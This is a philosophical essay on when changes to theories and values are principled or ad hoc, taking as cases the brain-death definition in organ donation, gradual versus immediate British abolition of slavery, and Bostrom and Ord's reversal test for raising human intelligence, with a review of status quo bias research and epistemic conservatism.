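Philosophers of science have tried to say when a change to a theory is a legitimate correction and when it is an ad hoc patch. Karl Popper thought scientists may rescue a theory with a new assumption only if they can test the assumption independently of the problem it solves. He imagined someone who says that the sea is rough because the god Neptune is angry, and whose only evidence of the god's anger is the rough sea. Nineteenth-century astronomers did better when Uranus strayed from its predicted path. They supposed that an unseen planet was pulling it, worked out where the planet should be, and found it there in 1846. (They called it Neptune.)

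Imre Lakatos, Popper's former colleague in London, judged a series of changes together. In his account, scientists protect the hard core of a research programme by adjusting a belt of other assumptions around it. The adjustments are progressive if they lead to new predictions and some of these come true. He called a change ad hoc if it predicted nothing new, if none of its new predictions had been confirmed, or if it did not grow out of the programme's own guiding ideas. He also warned that a failing programme may recover, so it can take decades to tell whether it has failed.

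In the transplant debate, the dead donor rule is the hard core and the definition of death is part of the protective belt. Moral rules don't make empirical predictions, so both tests have to change. To pass Popper's test, a repair now needs independent support, meaning that someone with no stake in this conflict would have a reason to accept it. To pass Lakatos's, it has to settle cases it was not made for, with answers people can accept after thinking about them.

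The Harvard committee's repair did badly on the first question. Its concern about hospital beds was separate from transplants, but neither full beds nor scarce organs are evidence that anyone is dead. Peter Singer and Charles Camosy report in Project Syndicate that the committee explicitly discussed the need to change the definition so that surgeons could get more organs. The concern about beds has since lost its force, because after a 1976 court case doctors could withdraw treatment from living patients. Capron and Kass made the repair less ad hoc by applying it to everyone, so it also affected inheritance, murder trials and families who did not want to donate.

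Bernat's argument about the body falling apart had support from biology and led to a definite prediction, so it was not ad hoc, but the prediction turned out to be false. In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics accepted the evidence against it, but most members kept the definition and gave a new reason for it, that a living body must do some work to keep itself going, such as trying to breathe. Lakatos would have been suspicious of a conclusion that survives each change in the reasons for it. But Bernat's idea that a stopped heart is only evidence about the brain has held up well. He published it decades before the dispute about restarting the circulation, and it gives a clear answer there, even if the clamps make that answer uncomfortable.

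The Commission's 2023 option would have removed the problem of the hypothalamus by leaving it out of the criteria for death. If the only reason for this change is that doctors don't test the hypothalamus, the change is ad hoc. It has independent support if someone can show that consciousness and breathing separate the living from the dead, a view British doctors have long relied on.

As its supporters presented it, the 2025 proposal fails the first question. Townhall quotes a post in which Jauhar called death "also a social choice" and gave the supply of organs as the reason to expand its definition. A reply in Public Discourse (2025) notes that the three doctors wanted more organs within the limits of the dead donor rule. But the rule protects patients by limiting what surgeons may do to get organs, and it cannot do that if the need for organs helps to decide who is dead. The words "on life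 support" also look ad hoc, since two patients might have the same brain damage and only one might need a machine.

Veatch had reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s, but his reason had nothing to do with organs. He thought consciousness was essential to being a person. So the same change can be a patch in one argument and a principled revision in another. However, Veatch's reason also applies to permanently unconscious patients who breathe without help, and few people would agree to bury them. The philosopher Elizabeth Linehan objected that treating a living person as a corpse is worse than treating a corpse as a living person, and that nobody can be sure a partly working brain has no consciousness.

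Refusing to count brain-dead patients as dead needs no new assumption, and the reasoning applies well beyond the case that prompted it. If a stopped heart could be restarted, the loss of circulation was not irreversible, so ordinary donation after the heart stops is also in doubt. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death* draws this conclusion and calls for a moratorium. This response passes both tests more easily than any redefinition, but thousands of people could die for lack of organs. A repair that is not ad hoc can therefore still be a bad choice.

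Truog and Miller's proposal also has independent support, because consent already explains why doctors may withdraw a ventilator. The proposal would help dying patients who want to give their organs and can't under the present rule. But it seems to apply equally to a conscious man who has decided to have his ventilator turned off tomorrow and would like to give his heart today. Supporters who find that unacceptable could restrict donation to unconscious patients, but they would need a reason for the restriction beyond their reluctance to accept this case.

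### Where the tests are hard to apply

The astronomers could look through a telescope to see whether the new planet was there, but people who want to know whether a moral repair gives the right answer in a new case have only their own judgement, which the old rule may have shaped. Most of us would be horrified to see a breathing body buried. Veatch could say that we feel this only because, until recently, everyone who breathed might wake up. We can't use the second test to decide whether this case shows that our feelings are mistaken or that his theory is.

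Another difficulty is whether usefulness can justify a definition of death. A scientist shouldn't adopt an assumption because it is convenient, but a legislature can reasonably set the age of adulthood at eighteen, even though nothing in particular happens to people on that birthday. If the legal definition of death is a line of this kind, as Truog thinks, then saving lives is a good reason to draw it in one place rather than another, and the need for organs counts as independent support. If the definition is instead meant to state a fact, appealing to the need for organs is special pleading. So people have to settle part of the dispute, namely what a definition of death is for, before they can apply the first test.

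The vagueness of the 1980 Act let people who disagreed about what death is agree about what to do, and for forty years the law mostly worked. The same vagueness would be a fault in a scientific theory, because it would make the theory harder to refute. Clinton thinks any successful revision will have to commit to clearer principles, but the Commission's failure in 2023 suggests that it may be much harder to get everyone to agree to such a revision. Some patches have prolonged a wrong, as happened with slavery, but this one also gave surgeons time to save or improve hundreds of thousands of lives, by Truog's estimate.

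## Gradual or immediate: the abolition of slavery in the British Empire

The history of slavery is a better test than the redefinition of death of whether small changes correct a mistake or protect it, because almost nobody now defends slavery, while people still disagree about whether doctors were right to redefine death. In the 1820s, about 800,000 enslaved people lived in Britain's colonies, most of them in the Caribbean. Nearly all British opponents of slavery wanted to improve these people's treatment first and free them gradually, though a few wanted to free them immediately.

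### Burke's plan

In about 1780, before there was any organised campaign against slavery, the politician Edmund Burke, whom later conservatives regarded as a founder, drafted a plan for ending it. Robert W. Smith, in *Edmund Burke's Negro Code*, notes that nobody introduced the plan in Parliament and that it did not appear in print until fifteen years after Burke's death.

Burke's *Sketch of the Negro Code* proposed to regulate the slave trade and plantation slavery, but set no date for ending either. A slave ship could carry no more than one adult for every ton and a half of its size. On each island the attorney general would become Protector of Negroes, with inspectors who reported to him twice a year. Nobody could give an enslaved person more than thirteen blows for one offence without a magistrate's order, and owners could not sell young children away from their parents. Someone aged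 thirty or over could buy his freedom, at a price set by two magistrates, if he had three children born in marriage and a minister's certificate of good behaviour. But if courts twice convicted a free black person of offences such as idleness or drunkenness, the Protector and two magistrates could sell him back into slavery.

Burke thought slavery had so crippled enslaved people's minds that the law would have to train them for freedom, by compulsion if necessary. He would have preferred to abolish the slave trade outright if it had been a separate matter. But he expected planters to keep finding new captives as long as slavery lasted, so he wanted to phase out both together.

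Burke's plan was gradual but large. It called for courts, churches, schools and inspectors across the islands, and he insisted that the parts were of little use separately. He dismissed the colonists' own reforms as "arrant trifling" because they included no means of enforcement.

Burke sent the plan to Henry Dundas, the Home Secretary, in April 1792. That month Dundas had persuaded the House of Commons to vote, by 230 to 85, to abolish the slave trade "gradually". Burke warned him that gradual abolition was not the same as remote abolition, and that a trade condemned to end would breed ill will. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts how the House of Lords then stalled and a backlash against the French Revolution weakened the campaign. Parliament did not end the trade until 1807, and in those fifteen years British ships took over half a million more people from Africa.

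### The policy of 1823

Many campaigners expected slavery to die out once the supply of captives stopped. When it had not by 1823, they founded a Society for the Mitigation and Gradual Abolition of Slavery. Its spokesman in Parliament, Thomas Fowell Buxton, proposed to free every child born after a certain date. Under his plan, most people already enslaved would have remained enslaved until they died.

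The government offered less. The Commons adopted a proposal by the Foreign Secretary, George Canning, to improve the treatment of enslaved people and prepare them for freedom. They were to be freed as soon as this was compatible with their own welfare, the safety of the colonies and a fair regard for private property. In July the Colonial Secretary, Lord Bathurst, asked the colonies to end the flogging of women, keep the whip out of the fields, and let enslaved people marry, testify in court and buy their freedom. The historian Carl Cone thought Bathurst's dispatch read like an expansion of Burke's plan.

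It lacked the part Burke had thought essential. Most colonies had their own legislatures, controlled by planters, which mostly ignored the request or put it off. Trinidad had no legislature, so the government could impose the rules there and appoint a Protector of Slaves. In Demerara, on the South American mainland, enslaved people heard rumours that the king had freed them and that their masters were hiding the news. Thousands rebelled in August 1823, and soldiers and courts killed many of them.

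### Heyrick's reply

In 1824 Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, published *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*, a pamphlet against the policy of gradual abolition. She directed much of it at her fellow abolitionists, who she thought had been far too polite to the planters.

One of Heyrick's arguments was that gradual plans make their own supporters indifferent. People are horrified when they first learn of a great wrong, but strong feeling does not last. If campaigners use that moment to demand a slow improvement, people get used to the wrong while they wait. Someone who can accept another person's slavery for a year, or even a month, can be brought to accept it indefinitely. Heyrick wrote that gradual emancipation would "beget a gradual indifference to emancipation itself". She thought this was already happening, because people were telling her that they were tired of the subject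 and would leave it to Parliament.

She also argued that delay served the planters, who gained another year of unpaid labour each year. Moderation had not won their goodwill, since gradual plans made them as furious as immediate ones. They took out their anger on the people they owned, so in her view a feeble attempt to help left those people worse off than no attempt. Reformers who waited for the planters to see that freedom was in the planters' own interest would wait for ever. An enslaved person had a right to liberty, and she thought the planter's possible losses should not weigh "a feather" against it.

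Her own remedy was a boycott of West Indian sugar. She compared Britons who bought it to receivers of stolen goods, and claimed that slavery would end if a tenth of them gave it up. She was far too hopeful. People who refused slave-grown sugar helped spread the campaign, but it took an Act of Parliament to end slavery.

The American publishers who reprinted the pamphlet in 1837 credited it with converting the leading British abolitionists, though the conversion was slow. The Society kept "gradual" in its name until 1830, and dropped it partly because women's groups threatened to withhold their money. Heyrick had predicted that public interest would die out if campaigners kept asking for gradual abolition. In 1833 well over a million people signed petitions against slavery, but the campaigners had stopped asking for gradual abolition by then, so the petitions do not show that she was wrong.

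The policy Heyrick attacked did some good. Women in Trinidad were better off once overseers could no longer legally flog them, and her answer that the reform might prolong slavery would have been little comfort to them. Reforms like this protect people now but may weaken the pressure for a larger change.

### Freedom in stages

At Christmas 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work under the leadership of Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist deacon. The strike turned into a rebellion, and the authorities executed several hundred people. Planters' attacks on white missionaries then angered churchgoers in Britain. A wider franchise in 1832 brought more opponents of slavery into the Commons, and in August 1833 Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act.

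The Act took effect on 1 August 1834 and immediately freed children under six. Everyone else became an "apprentice" and had to work for the former owner without pay for up to 45 hours a week, until 1840 for field workers and 1838 for others. Magistrates sent from Britain took over the owners' power to punish, and could still order floggings. The government also paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of its annual spending, and paid the freed people nothing.

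Supporters of apprenticeship described it as preparation for freedom, although field workers already knew how to cut cane. The historian Dexter Gabriel argues in *The Problems of Apprenticeship* (2023) that it preserved much of slavery under another name. This differs from the case of brain death, in which legislators kept a rule but changed which patients it covered. Apprentices resisted, and the British campaigner Joseph Sturge toured the islands and published what he saw. Under this pressure, the colonial legislatures freed everyone on 1 August 1838, two years earlier than planned for field workers. By then, a field worker could have done more than 9,000 hours of unpaid labour since the official end of slavery.

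### How defenders patched their case

When critics refuted one defence of slavery, its supporters usually had another. We can judge these replacement defences as we judged the redefinition of death, by whether anyone had independent reason to accept them and whether they held up in new cases.

Planters maintained that enslaved people were better fed and happier than English labourers. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), the American philosopher discusses a similar claim by slaveholders in the United States. She points out that enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south in any numbers to become slaves. Few people could escape from a Caribbean island, but enslaved workers rebelled in Barbados, Demerara and Jamaica within sixteen years, which was hard to reconcile with the planters' claim that they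 were happy.

Another defence was that enslaved people were not yet fit for freedom. Nobody could test this while they remained enslaved, and slavery caused much of the ignorance that defenders cited. Heyrick compared the delay to keeping a man in a plague hospital until he learned to enjoy fresh air. The same objection applies to Burke, who admitted that slavery had done the damage but wanted to repair it while people were still enslaved.

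Planters also made a factual prediction, that emancipation would lead to massacres. Heyrick noted that they had predicted rebellion decades earlier, when Parliament considered letting more air into the holds of slave ships. She relied on the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson, who had studied the emancipation of more than 500,000 people, many of them in the French colony of Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), and reported no violence by those whom the French had freed. His account was too optimistic, because Haiti's new rulers killed most of the remaining French colonists in 1804, after Napoleon had tried to restore slavery. Antigua provided a clearer test for the British, because its legislature rejected apprenticeship and freed everyone in 1834. There was no massacre there, or anywhere else in the British Caribbean when apprenticeship ended.

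The claim to compensation had the best independent support. Parliament had permitted people to buy slaves, and there is a general case for paying those who lose when a government changes the law. Heyrick replied that nobody compensated craftsmen when machines destroyed their trades. She added that if justice required a payment, the enslaved people had the first claim, because they had worked for nothing. The planters were asking for £64 million, or roughly £80 for each enslaved person, but they applied the principle of compensation only to themselves, which made a reasonable rule ad hoc.

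Abolitionists had their own convenient belief that free workers would produce more sugar than enslaved ones. After 1838, Jamaica's sugar production fell sharply. Anyone who had opposed slavery only because it was inefficient would have had reason to reconsider. Heyrick had repeated the claim about free labour but made clear that her case did not depend on it.

### Small in principle, large in practice

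Heyrick asked her readers to adopt few new values. She appealed to Christianity and the British constitution, which the planters also claimed to revere. She pointed out that some of the gentlemen who approved of hanging rebels in Demerara were probably sending money to the Greeks, who were then in revolt against the Ottoman Empire. To be consistent, they only had to think about the Caribbean as they already thought about Greece.

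Suppose a Briton in 1824 believed that nobody may seize an innocent person and live off his labour, except that planters may do it to Africans. Removing the exception is a small change by almost any count, and leaves him a simpler principle. Yet it requires him to support freeing 800,000 people, changing the law in some twenty colonies and possibly ruining many of his acquaintances. Michael Walzer, quoted in Moody-Adams's *Making Space for Justice*, thought moral progress consisted mostly of extending old principles to people they had excluded.

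Defenders of slavery often had to revise their principles. To keep the plantations as they were and go on believing that all people are equal before God, they needed some reason to regard Africans as different. Anderson thinks racist attitudes arose to justify slavery. If so, people made a large and terrible change to their moral beliefs in order to keep their institutions the same. Advice to change one's values as little as possible would have counted against that change.

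Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, doubts that the British needed to change their principles at all, because many of them arguably knew slavery was wrong long before they acted against it. In her view, they went along with the slave trade because their society treated it as part of national greatness, and turned against it when campaigners persuaded them it was a national disgrace. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah also emphasises honour and, according to The New York Review of Books, found that moral arguments had condemned slavery for a long time without changing how people behaved. A second objection concerns the timing of the campaign, which the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces to the American Revolution and its aftermath.

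Some people, however, really had not seen that slavery was wrong. John Newton, a devout Christian, worked in the slave trade without scruples. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to look back on it with horror only after others had begun campaigning against it.

The other objection is that many people never accepted the general principle. In *Vindicating universalism*, Blunden and Lane (2024) point out that for most of history people took the inferiority of strangers for granted, and that only recently did most come to believe that everyone has equal moral standing. Heyrick's argument was a small correction only for readers who already believed what they heard in church, while a planter who openly denied that Africans had rights would have had to change a great deal.

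### What argument could not do

Anderson uses abolition to develop a theory of how societies learn about morality. She thinks power is a major source of moral error, because people who can impose their wishes on others easily mistake what they want for what is right. One example is the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery but wanted to end it over decades. As Tam explains, he imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that under gradual abolition their masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Yet he demanded equal rights for women immediately, because their rights were being violated. He could have defended the difference by saying that women were unlikely to turn violent. Anderson argues that his fears came from his imagination, and that he had never had to hear what enslaved people thought of gradual abolition.

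Anderson therefore doubts that better arguments would have been enough. Slaveholders had many arguments too, and could carry on as before however the debate went. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), she gives a central role to what she calls contention, which includes argument as well as lawsuits, protest and revolution. Contention makes it harder for the powerful to ignore a complaint. It also provides evidence that an argument between slaveholders and white abolitionists could not. Anderson holds that moral rules are ones that everybody concerned could accept, so when people run away, break tools or go on strike, they show that they do not accept the rules they live under.

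People also learned from the results of emancipation, but those results were open to interpretation. Many freed people worked shorter hours for the planters and grew their own food. White observers, including abolitionists, often put this down to laziness, though they admired an Englishman who wanted to be his own master. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States helped to settle what freedom meant by contesting the terms of their work. They ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them.

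Tam objects that enslaved people did not take part equally or directly in the British campaign, where white Britons signed most of the petitions and boycotted slave-grown sugar. This is a good objection to Anderson's account of 1807, although a few black writers in London, such as Olaudah Equiano, were widely read. It is much weaker against her account of the 1830s, when a rebellion in Jamaica helped to bring about the Act and apprentices helped to end the apprenticeship system that followed.

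Blunden and Lane object that her method is circular. She recommends including everyone because it corrects bias, but that assumes everyone's complaints should count equally, which slaveholders denied. They try to support the assumption instead by arguing that it helps large groups of strangers cooperate. They are right about the circularity, but an argument can still persuade people who share its starting beliefs, and many British voters did believe that enslaved people had souls and feelings like their own.

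### The case for ending the trade first

Religion & Liberty's *Heroes and Monsters* presents British abolition as the art of compromise, and that view has much in its favor. In 1787 the first national committee chose to attack the slave trade and leave slavery itself for later. Parliament plainly had the power to regulate shipping, whereas a law to free people in the colonies would have raised the question of property at once. The historian Roger Anstey credited a still smaller step, an 1806 bill to stop British traders from supplying enemy and foreign colonies, which abolitionists supported and defended as a war measure. It ended a large part of the trade, and the general ban passed more easily the following year.

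The ban also weakened slavery in the Caribbean, where deaths on the sugar plantations outnumbered births. To stop smuggling, Parliament pressed the colonies to keep registers of everyone they held in slavery. By the early 1830s these registers showed that the enslaved population was shrinking. Buxton used the figures, which came out of the earlier, limited reform, to argue that slavery was killing people and should be abolished.

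The United States took the same first step, banning the import of slaves from 1808. But its enslaved population grew without imports, from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860, and slavery ended there only through a civil war. Even in Britain, Heyrick complained, people had abandoned their boycott after the victory of 1807 because they assumed the rest would follow. A partial reform seems to help when it weakens the institution and reformers keep asking for more. Burke's regulations might have strengthened slavery by making the plantations healthier, more stable and easier to defend.

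### Who had to wait

How large each plan looks depends on whose life we consider.

| Plan | A field worker aged thirty when it began | That worker's next child |
|---|---|---|
| Burke, 1780 | could buy freedom after meeting several conditions | enslaved, unless a parent bought the child's freedom |
| Buxton, 1823 | enslaved for life, unless able to buy freedom | free |
| The government, 1823 | enslaved, with better treatment if the colony agreed | enslaved |
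| Heyrick, 1824 | free at once | free |
| The Act of 1833 | unpaid work until 1840, later shortened to 1838 | free |

For a planter, Heyrick's plan was by far the most disruptive and the government's 1823 policy the least. Someone who only wanted to disturb existing arrangements as little as possible would have ranked the plans the same way. But the field worker had never consented to those arrangements, and the gentler a plan was to the planter, the longer she had to work for him. Heyrick found it especially unjust that Buxton meant to free people who had never been slaves and withhold freedom from those who had suffered most.

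This shows that a preference for small changes is unfair when the people who judge the size of the change are not the people who suffer from the delay. On 1 August 1834, when the governor of Trinidad tried to explain apprenticeship to a crowd outside Government House, they shouted back in French that they would not do six years. But it doesn't show that immediate change is always better, since a slower reform may be the only one that can pass. The 1833 bill had to get past legislators who owned plantations, and it needed the payment and the apprenticeship to do so.

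## Raising human intelligence: is a preference for small changes a bias?

The planters stood to gain financially from delay, but people also resist change when they have little to lose. Psychologists and economists call this status quo bias when they think it irrational, and Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that it explains much of the opposition to using medicine to improve human beings.

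The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord imagine that scientists find a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. Critics have predicted that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder and invent worse weapons, or that the rich would get the treatment first. One critic doubted that anyone would gain if everyone improved, and asked what would happen to the status of Eton and Oxford if everyone could go there. Bostrom and Ord set rights and duties aside and ask only whether the long-term consequences would be good. Nobody can calculate the answer, so people have to rely partly on intuition, which makes it important to know whether their intuitions are biased.

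Their test is to ask a critic whether she would favour lowering intelligence instead, by some equally safe method. Hardly anyone would. A critic who opposes both changes must think that people are now about as intelligent as they should be, so that a small change in either direction would make things worse. On a graph of how well things go at each level of intelligence, only a few points would be peaks, and it would be a coincidence if humanity were at one of them. She therefore owes us a reason to think that it is, and if she can't give one, we may suspect her of status quo bias.

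Some people pass the test by accepting that a change in the opposite direction would be good. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children, and he seems to think parents already have too much. By contrast, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried about much longer lives but said it would not favour shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord asked why the present lifespan should be the right one.

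### Reasons the present level might be best

They consider four answers that a critic could give. One is that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence. This kind of answer works well for the size of the human heart relative to the body, but less well for intelligence. A large brain needed more food when food was scarce, and it made childbirth dangerous. Most people now have enough to eat, and surgeons can perform caesareans. Reading and arithmetic are also useful in modern life, but were no use on the savannah. And evolution favours whatever helps people leave descendants, which may include cruelty and cheating.

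A critic could instead argue that the change itself would be too disruptive. The metric system is better than feet and pounds, but switching may not be worth the trouble for Americans. If a treatment made everyone four inches taller, we would need new doors and trousers and get little in return. Cleverer children would need new lessons, but schools rewrite their lessons anyway, and the disruption would happen only once while the benefits continued.

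She might appeal to risk. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty counts against a change only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen gains such as poetry or medicine. Greater intelligence might also help people deal with other dangers, such as pandemics.

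Finally, she might hold that we should benefit people who will exist anyway, and that we have no reason to replace them with different people whose lives would be better. A very large increase in intelligence might turn someone into a different person. But a moderate one would benefit the person who received it, just as eating lead paint would harm them. Children change enormously as they grow up, and we don't think this is bad for them.

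A separate objection is that the treatment would increase inequality if only the rich could buy it. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the world would then be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage. Few people who worry about inequality would say yes. Bostrom and Ord also ask whether nobody should have learned to read in the centuries when only elites had access to education.

### Poison in the water

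Their second test addresses all these answers together. Suppose a chemical that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Doctors have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the chemical begins to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than anyone was before the accident. Should they add more of the chemical to stay as they are?

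Almost everyone would say no. Bostrom and Ord argue that it would then also be good to use the therapy when there is no poison, because the result would be the same. A critic can't easily object that the change would be risky or disruptive, since she has already decided that these drawbacks don't justify adding poison.

The example works by separating two things people may mean by the status quo: the present level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody acts. This distinction also suggests the objection that our refusal to add poison might come from a bias towards leaving things alone, or from horror at poisoning people. In either case, the refusal would be weak evidence about whether higher intelligence is good. We can partly answer this objection by changing the story so that people have to act either way. If the town had to connect its taps to one of two reservoirs, one clean and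 one containing the chemical, I doubt many people would vote for the chemical.

Bostrom and Ord add in a footnote that the accident could happen again and again. Each time, people would take the therapy and later decline to restore the poison, and they would end up far more intelligent than we are. Bostrom and Ord ask when anyone should have stopped. The example of Gandhi's pills is a reason to be careful with this argument, since Gandhi also found each step acceptable.

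Both tests count much less against someone who only wants changes to be small than against someone who refuses any change. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the reversal test is less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. A cautious person could therefore agree to raise intelligence slightly, see what happens and then decide again. O'Hara (2016), in *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, recommends this policy for social reforms. He thinks societies are so complicated that nobody can know in advance what a reform will do, so changes should be small, reversible where possible, and rigorously evaluated before the next step. He also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the change, while Bostrom and Ord put it on anyone who rejects change in both directions. O'Hara thinks a conservative may welcome reform in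 a society in a terrible state, such as Syria in 2016, because there is less to lose, but he keeps the burden on the reformer even there.

### Do people favour whatever is already in place?

Bostrom and Ord need evidence that status quo bias is common. In one experiment they describe, researchers gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offered each student a swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. This isn't necessarily irrational, because the students may have become fond of their mugs. A survey of electricity customers in California is harder to explain that way. Some had a much more reliable supply than others. When researchers asked both groups to choose from the same six combinations of price and reliability, about 60 per cent of each group chose the one they already had, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the other group's.

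Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. One question asked some students to imagine they had inherited money from a great-uncle and to choose between four investments. In the version for other students, the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and they could move it at almost no cost. The table shows how the percentage of students who chose an option varied with whether it was the status quo.

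| Option, one of four | Already in place | No option in place | Another option in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 70–30 split of a road-safety budget | 52 | 18 | 16 |
| Municipal bonds | 47 | 32 | 21 |
| A college job on the East Coast | 65 | 52 | 29 |
| A red car | 53 | 22 | 15 |

Many of these percentages come from groups of only 20 to 50 students. Across all the questions, the results look roughly as though 17 per cent of the students picked whatever was already in place and the rest chose as they would have done otherwise. If voters behaved like this, two equally popular candidates would get 59 and 41 per cent of the vote when one of them already held the office. (Samuelson and Zeckhauser offer this only as an illustration.)

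The students also made smaller changes when they could choose from a range of values. Playing a water commissioner in a drought, they gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if he had given it 300,000. Another question asked what change in rent would persuade them to move office. Those in the old building would pay extra for the newer one, about 10 per cent of its rent, while those in the newer one wanted a reduction of about 22 per cent to leave.

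More than thirty years later, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions in two experiments with 311 and 316 Americans, having published their plans in advance. They calculated that the original study had on average only a 57 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. The bias appeared again in three of the questions. It was strongest for the road-safety budget, where the odds of choosing an option were at least 2.4 times as high when it was already in place as when another option was. It was weaker for jobs and investments, where some of the differences could have been due to chance. For the colour of a car, only two of the eight comparisons showed a clear effect.

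In the exception, changing the colour costs nothing and the buyer knows exactly what she will get. Someone who changes jobs, however, may have to move house and make new friends, and she can't be sure that she will like the work. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people may have considered such difficulties even though the questions did not mention them. People may also assume that someone has already checked an existing budget. So part of what looks like bias may be good sense, and people who hesitate to change human intelligence may be relying on similar assumptions. But a critic of Bostrom and Ord who makes this argument should be able to say what the drawbacks and risks are.

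### Does holding a belief give someone a reason to keep it?

Even if the critics of enhancement are biased, it may sometimes be rational to keep something because one already has it. Philosophers have mostly discussed this idea as it applies to beliefs, where it is called epistemic conservatism.

Gilbert Harman, an American philosopher, argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people need a preference for small changes in their beliefs. They don't keep track of why they believe things, because doing so would soon fill their minds with old evidence. If they had to drop every belief they could no longer defend, they would have few left. Harman therefore thought that people may keep a belief unless they have a special reason to doubt it, and that they should avoid unnecessary revisions, since revising takes time and effort.

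In Harman's example, a student called Karen learns from an aptitude test that she is good at science and music and bad at history. She had done well in history, so she concludes that the course was easy. Days later she hears that the results were someone else's. On Harman's view, she may keep her opinion of the history course if she has forgotten how she reached it, but she must give it up if she realises that it rested entirely on the wrong results.

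Much of this also applies to values. Few people remember how they came to value honesty, and Grüne-Yanoff gave both forgotten reasoning and the effort of revising as grounds for conservatism about preferences. But Karen loses her permission if she discovers that her evidence was bad, and someone who values loyalty for its own sake may have no evidence that could turn out to be bad. Harman's argument would then protect her basic values more securely than her beliefs, without giving her any more reason to trust those values. The argument from effort applies fully to values, but it also protects prejudices, which can take years to get rid of.

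Lawrence Sklar defended a narrower rule in "Methodological Conservatism" (1975). He thought it would be unreasonable for someone to abandon a theory they believe merely because they hear of a rival that is no better supported. Clever people can often invent another theory that fits the same observations, so without a rule like this a scientist might have to suspend judgement about nearly everything.

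Sklar's rule works better for values than for beliefs in one way. A scientist who can't decide between two theories can wait, but a woman who can't decide between nursing and teaching still has to earn a living. If she is already a nurse and thinks teaching would be equally good, she does nothing wrong by staying or by leaving. The rule would no longer apply if she came to think teaching was better, and it gives little guidance about the size of a change. If she has to revise her values and two revisions seem equally good, the rule gives her no reason to prefer the smaller one, because she has not yet adopted either.

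David Christensen objected to the whole idea in "Conservatism in Epistemology" (1994). He denied that a belief gains merit from being one's own. Suppose two historians study the same letter, and the evidence fits 1640 and 1650 equally well. One has long believed in the earlier date and the other in the later. Under Sklar's rule both may keep their beliefs, yet the letter has only one date, whoever is reading it. Christensen thought that when keeping an old belief does seem reasonable, it is because we have grounds to think our earlier selves were well informed. But then we should give equal weight to the belief of an equally well-informed friend.

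A defender of Sklar can reply that the historians are permitted to keep their beliefs even if those beliefs have no special merit. Another reply is that a person can't check whether her earlier self was well informed without relying on some of her present beliefs, just as Neurath's sailors have to stand on some of the planks. This is true, but it gives her no reason to favour the particular belief she is checking. I think Christensen is right about evidence, and what remains of conservatism after his objection is mostly advice about saving effort.

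His objection is weaker against personal values. A father should care more about his own daughter than about an equally charming child next door, and he need not think that she has more merit. Someone who has played the cello for thirty years has a reason to keep playing that an equally talented stranger lacks. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, makes a similar point about himself. He would need more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy to be a great basketball player, and he thinks his present attitudes may legitimately affect which life would be better for him. But the objection applies fully to principles about how to treat other people, since a planter's already believing that he could own Africans gave him no reason to keep believing it.

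### Arguments that apply only to values

An agent considering a change to its values has to judge the change by the values it has now. If the change would make it want something else, it can usually expect to get less of what it wants now. So it seems to have a reason to avoid such changes and to keep unavoidable ones small.

This argument would let anyone pass the reversal test. The woman who divides ten hours between her parents and music gives them equal weight. By her present standard, she would lose a little if the weight on music fell to 0.9 or rose to 1.1. Her present weight is therefore at a peak, but only because she is using it to measure the alternatives. If she had started with a weight of 0.5 or 2, she would have found that weight exactly right. She learns nothing from this peak because it is guaranteed, whereas a peak at our present level of intelligence would be a surprising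 discovery about the world.

A miser can therefore use the argument as well as a saint can, since becoming more generous would leave him with less money. The argument explains why agents tend to keep their values, but it gives nobody else a reason to be glad that they do. It also doesn't always favour keeping them, because people have values about their own values. A short-tempered man may want to become patient, and by his present standard a large change in his temper might be better than a small one.

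Another argument is that inherited values preserve the lessons of experience. Generations of people may have learned from bad experiences that it is best to keep promises and look after guests, even if nobody now can explain all the reasons. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) goes further and proposes that the preference for the status quo may itself contain some lasting wisdom, because it has helped people adapt.

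Bostrom and Ord accept an appeal to evolution only if a trait plays the same part in life as it used to, its costs and benefits have not changed, evolution had time to reach the best level, and what helped our ancestors reproduce is also what makes life go well. We can set the same conditions for trusting an inherited value. Suppose herders who live far from any court learn to admire quick revenge, because thieves leave vengeful families alone. When their grandchildren move to a city with police, the custom only gets people killed. A custom may also have survived because it suited those with the power to enforce it, as slavery did, so we need to ask whose experience shaped it.

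Someone who has no answers to these questions might still follow O'Hara's advice and change a value slightly, in a way she can undo. But values are hard to change back. A reformer who dislikes the results of a new tax can repeal it, while a person who has stopped caring about her religion may not want to start again.

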